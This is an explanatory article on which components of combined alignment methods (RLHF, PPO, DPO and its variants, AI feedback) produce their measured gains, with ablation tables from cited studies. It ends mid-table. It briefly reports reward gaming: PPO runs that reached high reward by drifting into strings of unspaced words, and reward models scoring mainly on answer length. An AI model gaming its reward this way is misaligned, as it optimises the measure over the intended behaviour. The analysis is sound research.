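# Which part of a combined alignment method does the work: RLHF, constitutional training, debate and other cases taken apart

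## What a bundled alignment method is and how its parts are tested

Alignment methods are procedures for making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. For language models, such a method usually changes several things at once, such as the training data, the source of the feedback, the training algorithm, the prompt and the amount of computing. A bundled method is an alignment method that introduces several changes together and comes with a measurement of their joint effect. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the word "bundle" for proposed methods across computer science and points out that the headline number, which compares the bundle with a baseline, does not show which part of the bundle produced the gain.

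The best-known bundled method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people prefer. The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built in three stages (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

### The three stages of RLHF

Alignment training starts with a base model, a language model that has only been pretrained. A base model continues text, which is often different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. When prompted for the US president in 2006, the model produces the right name and then continues with stray facts about senators, search metadata and the calendar.

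Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For InstructGPT, the researchers trained GPT-3 on demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors, covering about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes the reward model, a model trained on preference comparisons to score responses. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and for each pair the training minimizes

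−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response the contractor preferred, y₂ the other one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes its own responses to about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

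r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the model from which this stage started. The second term penalizes drift away from that starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

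Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this stage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO samples new responses, scores them and takes several update steps on the batch. To keep those steps from growing too large, it clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio further doesn't improve the training objective.

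Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither the sampling nor a separate reward model. They started from the same penalized objective and showed that its best solution has a closed form. It follows that the reward equals β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Putting this expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

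−log σ( β log[ π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ] − β log[ π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ] )

DPO therefore fits the stored comparisons directly, much as SFT fits stored answers.

### How much changes between the method and its baseline

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. This figure measures the combined effect of the demonstrations, the rankings, the reward model, PPO, the drift penalty and the ordinary pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning updates.

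Ouyang and colleagues partly separated the effects of InstructGPT's components. A carefully written prompt improved GPT-3 without further training and cut InstructGPT's win rate against it from 85% to 71%. SFT improved on the prompt, and PPO improved on SFT. Adding pretraining text made little difference to the contractors' preferences but reversed much of the decline PPO had caused on public benchmarks, so whether it helped depends on the measure used.

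The SFT baseline and the PPO models differed in more than reinforcement learning, so comparing them is not quite a clean test of it. The SFT baseline trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (full passes through the data). The PPO models started from a different SFT run, which lasted 2 epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining text. They also drew on the 33,000 ranked prompts, which affected the SFT baseline only when the researchers used the reward model to pick its best version. Training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest SFT model and 60 for the largest InstructGPT model. These differences don't cast doubt on the gain, but they mean it is the effect of the whole package, and the experiment doesn't justify crediting it to PPO as an algorithm. Lambert, who wrote a book about RLHF, still calls the question of what RLHF offers models hard to answer.

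### Removing parts and adding them

A component is one separable part of a bundled method, such as a dataset, a reward signal, a training stage or a round of argument. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures what changes. A leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time from the full method, while an add-one-in experiment adds one component at a time to the baseline. Krishnamachari also recommends replacing a component with a simpler counterpart, where one exists, as the most rigorous test of whether the specific design matters.

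*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent pipeline from Amazon, is a full-scale example of add-one-in. The team trained an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight consecutive stages, from SFT to RLHF, and compared each later stage with the checkpoint before it. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5. An instruction-following stage raised the IFBench score from 63.8 to 77.8, and the final RLHF stage raised the win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

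Each of these figures measures the effect of adding one stage after the earlier ones, in one particular order. Chang and colleagues report that the instruction-following stage gained more when it followed the reasoning stage than when it followed SFT directly, so a different order would have produced different figures. They also acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full ablations.

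An invented example shows how order can matter. Suppose a method combines a better set of example answers (A) with a round of preference training (B), and both mainly teach the model to stick to the requested format.

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 |
| A alone | 60 |
| B alone | 60 |
| A and B | 62 |

In a leave-one-out test, removing either A or B lowers the score by 2 points, so both look dispensable. Both look valuable in an add-one-in test, because either one alone raises the baseline score by 10 points. Both results are correct, but the full method gains 12 points, while the leave-one-out losses total 4 and the separate gains total 20. If a researcher adds the components one after the other, whichever goes first is credited with 10 points and the other with 2.

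The reason is an interaction, meaning that a component's effect depends on which other components are present. A adds 10 points without B and 2 points with it, an interaction of minus 8. Interactions can also be positive. If the baseline, A alone and B alone each scored 50 and the two together scored 62, adding either one to the baseline would not change the score, while removing either one from the full method would eliminate the entire gain. Krishnamachari warns that changing one factor at a time from a fixed default cannot detect such a case. Factorial designs, which run every combination, and Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over all orders of adding the components, account for interactions more fully but require more runs.

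The question of which part produces a method's results therefore has more than one correct answer, and the useful one depends on the decision being made. A developer who already runs the full method and wants to save money needs the leave-one-out figure, while someone who has a plain baseline and can make only one change needs the add-one-in figure.

Three claims about a component are often confused. A component is necessary for a result if the result disappears without it. It is sufficient if adding it to the baseline produces the result without the other components. It is useful if it improves the score in at least one combination that someone might want to use. In the example, A and B are both useful. Either one alone is enough to reach a score of 60, so each is sufficient for that score and neither is necessary. Reaching 62 takes both, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. We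 can check a claim that a method works "because of A" only if we know the target result and the comparison.

Small differences in score can also be noise. Chang and colleagues repeatedly evaluated the same SFT checkpoint under the same conditions on a 30-problem mathematics test, and its score varied by 4.6 points. On a test that noisy, a 2-point drop after removing one component cannot show whether that component matters.

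### What taking a method apart can reveal

Sometimes tests confirm that the credited component produces the gain, because the gain disappears when researchers remove the component or replace it with something uninformative. In other cases the tests lead to credit reassignment, which means attributing the gain to something else. That may be another part of the bundle, such as the model that wrote the training examples rather than the feedback. It may also be something outside the method, such as an ability the base model already had or an incidental feature that raised the evaluation scores. Sometimes the effect depends on conditions such as the model family, the task or the other components, so no single verdict applies in every case.

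### Precedents in machine learning

Researchers had encountered these problems before RLHF became common. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains as one of four bad habits in their field. They argued that too many authors propose several tweaks without proper ablations, which leads readers to think all the tweaks are necessary when sometimes only one produced the improvement. Their main example was work by Gábor Melis and colleagues, who traced a series of published improvements in language modeling to better hyperparameter tuning (the choice of settings such as the learning rate). With equal tuning, the LSTM, a network design hardly changed since 1997, beat the newer architectures. But Lipton and Steinhardt called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method"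 and recommended robustness checks and error analysis as well.

PPO is the next well-known case. It succeeded trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that explicitly limits how far each update may move the model, and the usual explanation for PPO's better results was its clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined the standard PPO code and found nine other details that the TRPO baselines lacked, including reward scaling, a special initialization of the network and a declining learning rate. They then tested both algorithms with and without such details on three simulated walking and hopping tasks, averaging each result over at least 80 trained agents.

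| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with code-level details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO without code-level details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO as usually run | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

Without the details, switching from TRPO to PPO changed the reward by −56, +99 and +88. Adding the details to TRPO raised it by 259, 423 and 444. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and the table bears them out. It also contains sizable interactions, which point in different directions. On Walker2d the details were worth 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO, so that TRPO with the details closed only about half the gap to PPO. On Humanoid they were worth 132 to PPO and 444 to TRPO, and the upgraded TRPO came out on top. (The two sets of details were not identical, since some needed adapting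 to TRPO.)

Two ablations of the same component can disagree, as they did for clipping in PPO. Schulman and colleagues tested it in the original PPO paper on seven tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a drift penalty, the average fell to −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. By that test, PPO needs clipping or some substitute for it. Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping, but they then retuned everything else. Their version scored 831 on Humanoid against 806 for ordinary PPO, 2371 against 2513 on Hopper, and 2867 against 3292 on Walker2d. They judged clipping unnecessary for high performance, which seems fair for Humanoid and Hopper but not for Walker2d, where their version fell clearly short.

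The difference was in the remaining settings. Schulman and colleagues held them fixed, while the retuned version ended up with learning rates four to eight times lower than those of ordinary PPO. Smaller steps plausibly do some of what clipping does, so the two would resemble A and B in the invented example.

Similar findings have followed for language models. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compares the many competing techniques for training models to reason with reinforcement learning. Two of them, a way of normalizing the reward signal and a way of averaging the loss over tokens, were enough for the plain PPO loss to outperform popular algorithms with more parts. According to Lambert, no clearly influential model used DPO for months after its publication in May 2023, and the models that finally made it well known all depended on someone finding a lower learning rate.

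## RLHF: preference data, training algorithm and answer length

InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 came from a combination of demonstrations, rankings, a reward model and PPO. Some later developers replaced PPO with DPO, and many took their preferences from public datasets instead of hired contractors. From 2023 on, several research groups varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model or the training prompts while keeping most of the method fixed. They also tested an alternative explanation for the gains, that RLHF mostly teaches models to write longer answers.

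### What separates PPO from DPO besides the formula

PPO and DPO both aim for a high reward with limited drift from the starting model, but they differ in more than the formula. PPO trains on responses the model writes during training, so its data change as the model does, while DPO trains on a fixed set that other models may have written. Because PPO uses a separate reward model, it can also train on prompts for which nobody has ranked any responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO's practical drawbacks. Writing responses during training is slow, and PPO also has to train a value model, a network that predicts the reward an unfinished response will earn. These extra parts add settings to tune, so a PPO run that fails to beat DPO may have been poorly tuned.

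The two can also end in different places, although they derive from the same objective. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example. A model has three possible responses and starts with probability 0.5 on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0 on the third. The only stored comparison prefers the first to the second. If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for those two, the DPO loss reduces to

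log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

which reaches its minimum as soon as b is 0, however small a becomes. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody ever compared the third response with anything. PPO cannot end there, because the drift penalty is infinite for a response whose starting probability is zero. Real language models rarely rule a response out completely, so the example is extreme. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

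### Four components varied in turn

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest of the early component studies. They started from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and scored every trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model's average score was 56.8.

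They first varied the data. Using DPO each time, they trained the model on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately.

| Preference data | Origin | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-2 | web votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | web votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| PRM800k | human labels | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human labels | 20,465 | 54.7 |
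| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human labels | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| HH-RLHF | human labels | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | human labels | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
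| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart. About half of that gap comes from the two Chatbot Arena sets, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. The other datasets range from 56.2 to 61.0. Dataset size explains little of the difference, since HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the comparisons. The gains were concentrated in truthfulness, which the better UltraFeedback version raised from 56.6 to 69.3, and instruction following, which it raised from 44.2 to 52.8. No dataset moved factuality by more than a point.

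Most of these datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labels at once, so the effect of "data" here combines all three. The cleanest comparison is between the two UltraFeedback versions, which contain the same responses. Averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness beat using a single overall rating by 0.7 points.

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five of the datasets, using the same starting model and the same labeled comparisons, at most 60,908 per dataset. PPO scored higher on all five, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The leads they headline, up to 2.5% in mathematics and up to 1.2% in general domains, are PPO's best cases. PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The safety lead comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena 2023, where PPO preserved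 more of the starting model's safety than DPO did (79.4 against 67.3). On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. The PPO models also reasoned step by step far more often, which may explain part of the lead in reasoning.

Better reward models did little to improve PPO's results. A 13B reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly. A model of the same size trained only on UltraFeedback scored 61.0. Yet PPO averaged 61.6 with the mixture-trained reward model and 62.2 with the UltraFeedback one. A 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average to 62.8, mainly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 53% to 58%.

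Finally, they changed the prompts for which PPO generates responses. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70B reward model, GSM8K accuracy reached 62%, up from 46% for the SFT model. A broader pool with extra mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the overall score (62.4 instead of 62.8).

Ivison and colleagues ranked preference data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. The gains in their best results follow the same order. DPO on the best dataset raised the model's score from 56.8 to 61.0, PPO raised it to 62.2, and a larger reward model raised it to 62.8, while broader prompts lowered it to 62.4. But the ranking depends on which options the team tested. They tried 14 datasets, some of which made the model worse, and only two algorithms. A developer who already uses UltraFeedback would gain nothing from switching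 to another of those datasets, so for that developer the algorithm matters most.

The ranking also did not fully hold on a second model, Llama 3 8B. There, DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the 70B reward model 65.8. When the team added the broader prompts, the average dropped to 58.9, largely because reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The choice of prompts, which mattered least on the first model, made the largest difference between PPO runs on the second. A single bad run may explain the drop, but in that case the ranking also depends on how reliable the individual runs were.

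### The missing details in PPO

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, yet DPO models often led the academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from how academics implemented PPO, and tested this by adding three details to a basic version, one after another.

The first detail was advantage normalization. A response's advantage is how much better it scored than the value model predicted, and normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Next they enlarged the batch, which had held 64 responses. Last, they replaced the fixed reference model in the drift penalty with a slowly updated moving average of the model in training.

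| | HH-RLHF dialogue, reward | APPS introductory problems | APPS competition problems | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

APPS and CodeContest are programming benchmarks. Each percentage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt passed the tests, out of 5 attempts per problem on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContest.

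Missing details explain why PPO looked weak at programming. Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, but PPO with all three details solved more than the SFT model. In dialogue, the details made little difference. They added 0.012 to a gain of 0.174, and even basic PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611 on the same measure.

On CodeContest, with ten submissions per problem, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code, so its training had evidently failed. This is weak evidence about what DPO could do with better settings, especially since its early reputation depended on someone finding the right learning rate. The gap was smaller in dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with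 the rest tied.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) counted 25 implementation details in a working PPO pipeline when they reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, and they describe them in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. One concerns the marker that ends a text. Many programmers also use it to pad short examples to a common length, and because training ignores padding, the model never learns to stop. Another is a fixed score of −1 for any summary that lacks the end marker, because the reward model's score is meaningless without it.

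The reproduction worked with a single learning rate for all three stages. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The team ran each model size with four random seeds and published the failures. Two of the 1B runs reached a high reward by drifting far from the SFT model, and wrote strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. For most of the 25 details, Huang and colleagues explain the reason but don't measure the effect, so the list shows what a careful implementation includes but not how much each item contributes.

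They also tested whether DPO makes a separate reward model unnecessary, since a DPO model in theory contains its own reward. They trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order, and the DPO reward was less accurate on held-out comparisons at all three model sizes. One possible reason is that a reward model can change its score through a single output layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to achieve the same change.

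### Fresh responses and the starting model

Xu and colleagues also looked for the source of DPO's weakness, using a dataset that rates responses for safety and helpfulness. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on general instructions. After PPO training, 99.5% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO.

The stored responses differed considerably from the model's own, and reducing the mismatch closed most of the gap. After the researchers first trained the model on safe responses from the same dataset, DPO reached 71.8%. They then replaced the stored pairs with the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, and repeated this with each new model. DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds but still scored lower on helpfulness than PPO (−2.96 against +1.69, relative to a published reference model). This repeated version of DPO adds two of PPO's components at once, fresh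 responses and a reward model, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of fresh sampling better, though in a setting where a program can check the answers. It compares two training methods. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples several attempts at each problem and trains on the correct ones, as in SFT. GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value model, scores each attempt against the others for the same problem and keeps sampling as the model changes. GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points on a curated set of problems. Three rounds of rejection sampling, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of those points.

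Fresh samples thus account for about 30% of GRPO's lead in this experiment. The share might be higher with more rounds, since three only roughly approximate continuous sampling. The rest of the lead may come from the incorrect attempts, which rejection sampling throws away. The experiment used one base model and one family of synthetic tasks, so the 30% figure may not apply to RLHF on conversations.

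What the model learned before preference training also matters. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports win rates on HH-RLHF, excluding ties, against the instruction-tuned model each experiment started from.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |

DPO alone did not help either model. The Qwen model trained with SFT and then DPO won 82.0% of the decided comparisons, but SFT alone reached 79.0%. Anyone who saw only the final figure and the method's name would credit DPO with a gain that came mainly from SFT. For Gemma, SFT made almost no difference, and DPO after it added about four points.

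### Do the variants of DPO differ?

Researchers have proposed dozens of modified DPO losses, usually with results that beat the original. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares eight losses under one procedure. Every model first went through the same SFT stage. The team then tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss, and compared the best results.

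Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, needed changes to fit this procedure because they originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no β. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to everyday instructions, moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. Adding and tuning β brought further gains of 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in a second setup with more SFT data. On a summarization task, tuning β alone improved ASFT's result by 43.4 points. Without these changes, a comparison of ASFT with DPO would have measured mostly the effect of lacking a separate SFT stage and β.

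The table gives win rates after tuning for a 3B Llama model on Reddit summaries and an 8B Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down.

| Loss | Type | Summaries (3B) | ArenaHard (8B) |
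|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On summaries, nearly all the losses tie. On ArenaHard, the four pairwise losses are too close to rank, given uncertainties of about 2 points each, but all four beat all four pointwise losses. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this clean would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but a 3B model on the harder data gave mixed results. "Blur" therefore fairly describes the differences within each type but overstates the similarity across types, where the best and worst losses are 8 points apart.

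Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste model capacity on pairs the model already ranks correctly, because they keep pushing the two scores apart. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it can't use that capacity well with either type of loss, so the type of loss should matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. This explanation fits their results but is still a hypothesis.

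Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K problems with DPO and 19 alternatives, five runs each, using each method's published default settings. With DPO, the model solved 49.8% of the test problems. None of the alternatives was significantly better, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

The absence of winners is not conclusive, because Li made 19 comparisons and therefore required a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.013. A true advantage of that size would matter to most developers. Li also found that the software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with the same training loss, which makes the error bars hard to trust. Li fixed the fault and reran the five main methods, and their ranking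 did not change.

SimPO's rank varies between experiments, so a single ranking settles little. It came last in Li's 1.5B experiments and first at 7B, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. It also had the highest ArenaHard score in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned it. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but part of it concerns answer format. At 7B the SFT model lost 3.9 points because the scoring program didn't accept the format of some answers, while SimPO's model kept to the required format. Format had a much larger effect at 3B, where the model scored 10.7% before Li's training when the program required the exact format and 62.9% when it accepted any recognizable answer.

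The choice of method also mattered far less outside the training task. Five methods that were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K differed by 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Answer length

Most of these comparisons rely on a human or machine judge, and judges tend to favor long answers. RLHF models write longer answers than SFT models, which researchers had long noted and mostly dismissed as a side effect. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer answers.

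The most direct experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and otherwise ran PPO as usual. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, this model won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model, and standard PPO won 58%. On RLCD, a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%. Since 50% means no improvement, rewarding length alone reproduced 6 of the 8 points gained on WebGPT and the entire gain on RLCD.

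This is close to a placebo control, which keeps the procedure but replaces the supposed active component with an uninformative one. Length isn't quite uninformative, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. The longer answers may really have been better, or the judge may merely have preferred them. Either way, the learned reward added little that a word count would not have supplied. In a second test, *A Long Way to Go* compares PPO and SFT responses of similar length, and in two settings PPO's advantage disappeared. The researchers traced the problem to the reward models, whose scores depended heavily on length.

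These results come from the public datasets and reward models of 2023, and they did not hold everywhere. Huang and colleagues found that their PPO models also wrote longer summaries than their SFT models. But when they grouped the summaries by length relative to the human-written reference, PPO beat SFT in every group, so length accounted for only part of the gain.

In the same study, length did explain another component's effect. Some PPO implementations divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Models trained this way won less often, but they also wrote shorter summaries. At equal length, models trained with and without this step performed about the same.

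In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues added a length correction to AlpacaEval. They fit a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and used it to predict what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the 8B Llama model's scores with and without this correction.

| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Raw | Length-controlled |
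|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 17.8% | 24.1% |

DPO's gain over SFT is about as large with the length correction as without it, so length can't explain the gain. DPO is ahead of ORPO on the raw score, but ORPO is slightly ahead on the corrected one. When two methods are this close, a claim that one is better may depend entirely on how the evaluation treats length. The correction removes only the influence of length, so any preference the judge has for lists, headings or a confident tone still affects the scores.

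### Which stage makes a model's answers more alike

As a side effect, alignment training also makes a model give much the same answer whenever it is asked the same question, whereas a base model's answers vary widely. Different studies have attributed this loss of variety to SFT, DPO or the reward. When developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, researchers can look for the point where the variety disappears.

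Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied output diversity in the 7B models of Olmo 3, an open model family. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct models both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, but on different data. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

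| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO appears to remove almost no variety from the Think models' outputs but much more from the Instruct models'. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the SFT data for Think came from only two teacher models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. As with the two overlapping components in the invented example, most of the loss is attributed to the earlier stage. Both sequences ended with nearly the same amount of variety.

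The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so its −38 combines a loss of 62 points with a later gain of 24. The broader data may have restored some of the variety, or any further training may have done so. Karouzos and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that Think models give less varied answers because they write out their reasoning first. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell but the answers became no more varied.

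These comparisons also use finished checkpoints, between which the data, the algorithm and the order of the stages all change together. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which traces a different ability through the checkpoints of an older model, OLMo 2 7B, warns that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of one training objective. To separate the effect of SFT data from that of SFT as a method, someone would have to train the same base model once on narrow data and once on broad data, and keep everything else the same.

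Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained, so most of the narrowing came from removing wrong programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% remained. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

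## AI feedback: the feedback or the stronger teacher model

The preference datasets that did best in Ivison and colleagues' comparison contained no human judgments. In the best one, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with preference labels from an AI model. The idea goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and the name often covers DPO on such labels too. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Their human raters had no clear preference between summaries from models trained on AI labels and those from models trained on human labels.

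AI labels can therefore replace human labels, at least on some tasks. It is harder to tell whether the feedback stage itself causes the gains over SFT, because the feedback often comes from a stronger model than the one that produced the SFT data.

### The recipe of 2023

The teacher is the model that writes the example answers for SFT, and the critic is the model that judges which of two answers is better. In 2023, developers of open models commonly trained them on GPT-3.5 answers from datasets such as ShareGPT and UltraChat, then ran DPO on labels from GPT-4. The DPO stage seemed to help. *RLHF progress*, Lambert's post in the Interconnects newsletter, reports that Tülu 2 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 5 points in the first epoch of DPO and by another 4 in the second. Lambert was unsure whether such gains, measured by a GPT-4 evaluator, reflected the changes his team wanted.

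The preference stage replaces imitation with comparison and also introduces GPT-4. Either change could raise the score. Separating their effects requires running SFT on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts.

### GPT-4 as teacher, critic or both

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They took about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT prompts that already had GPT-3.5 answers and collected new answers from GPT-4 and Claude. Their base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

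The researchers trained the models without feedback using SFT on all the prompts. They trained the models with feedback using SFT on 10% of the prompts and preference training on the other 90%, because a test with Llama 7B had shown little benefit from SFT data beyond the first 10%. For each preference prompt, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from the SFT model, asked the critic to choose between them, and trained on the choices with DPO.

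They scored every model on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. The critic also served as the evaluator, comparing each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older instruction-tuned GPT-3.

| Arm | SFT answers | Preference labels | Mistral 7B | Across base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | GPT-3.5 | none | about 57% | lowest scores |
| Weak teacher, strong critic | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 71.1% | often more than 10 points higher |
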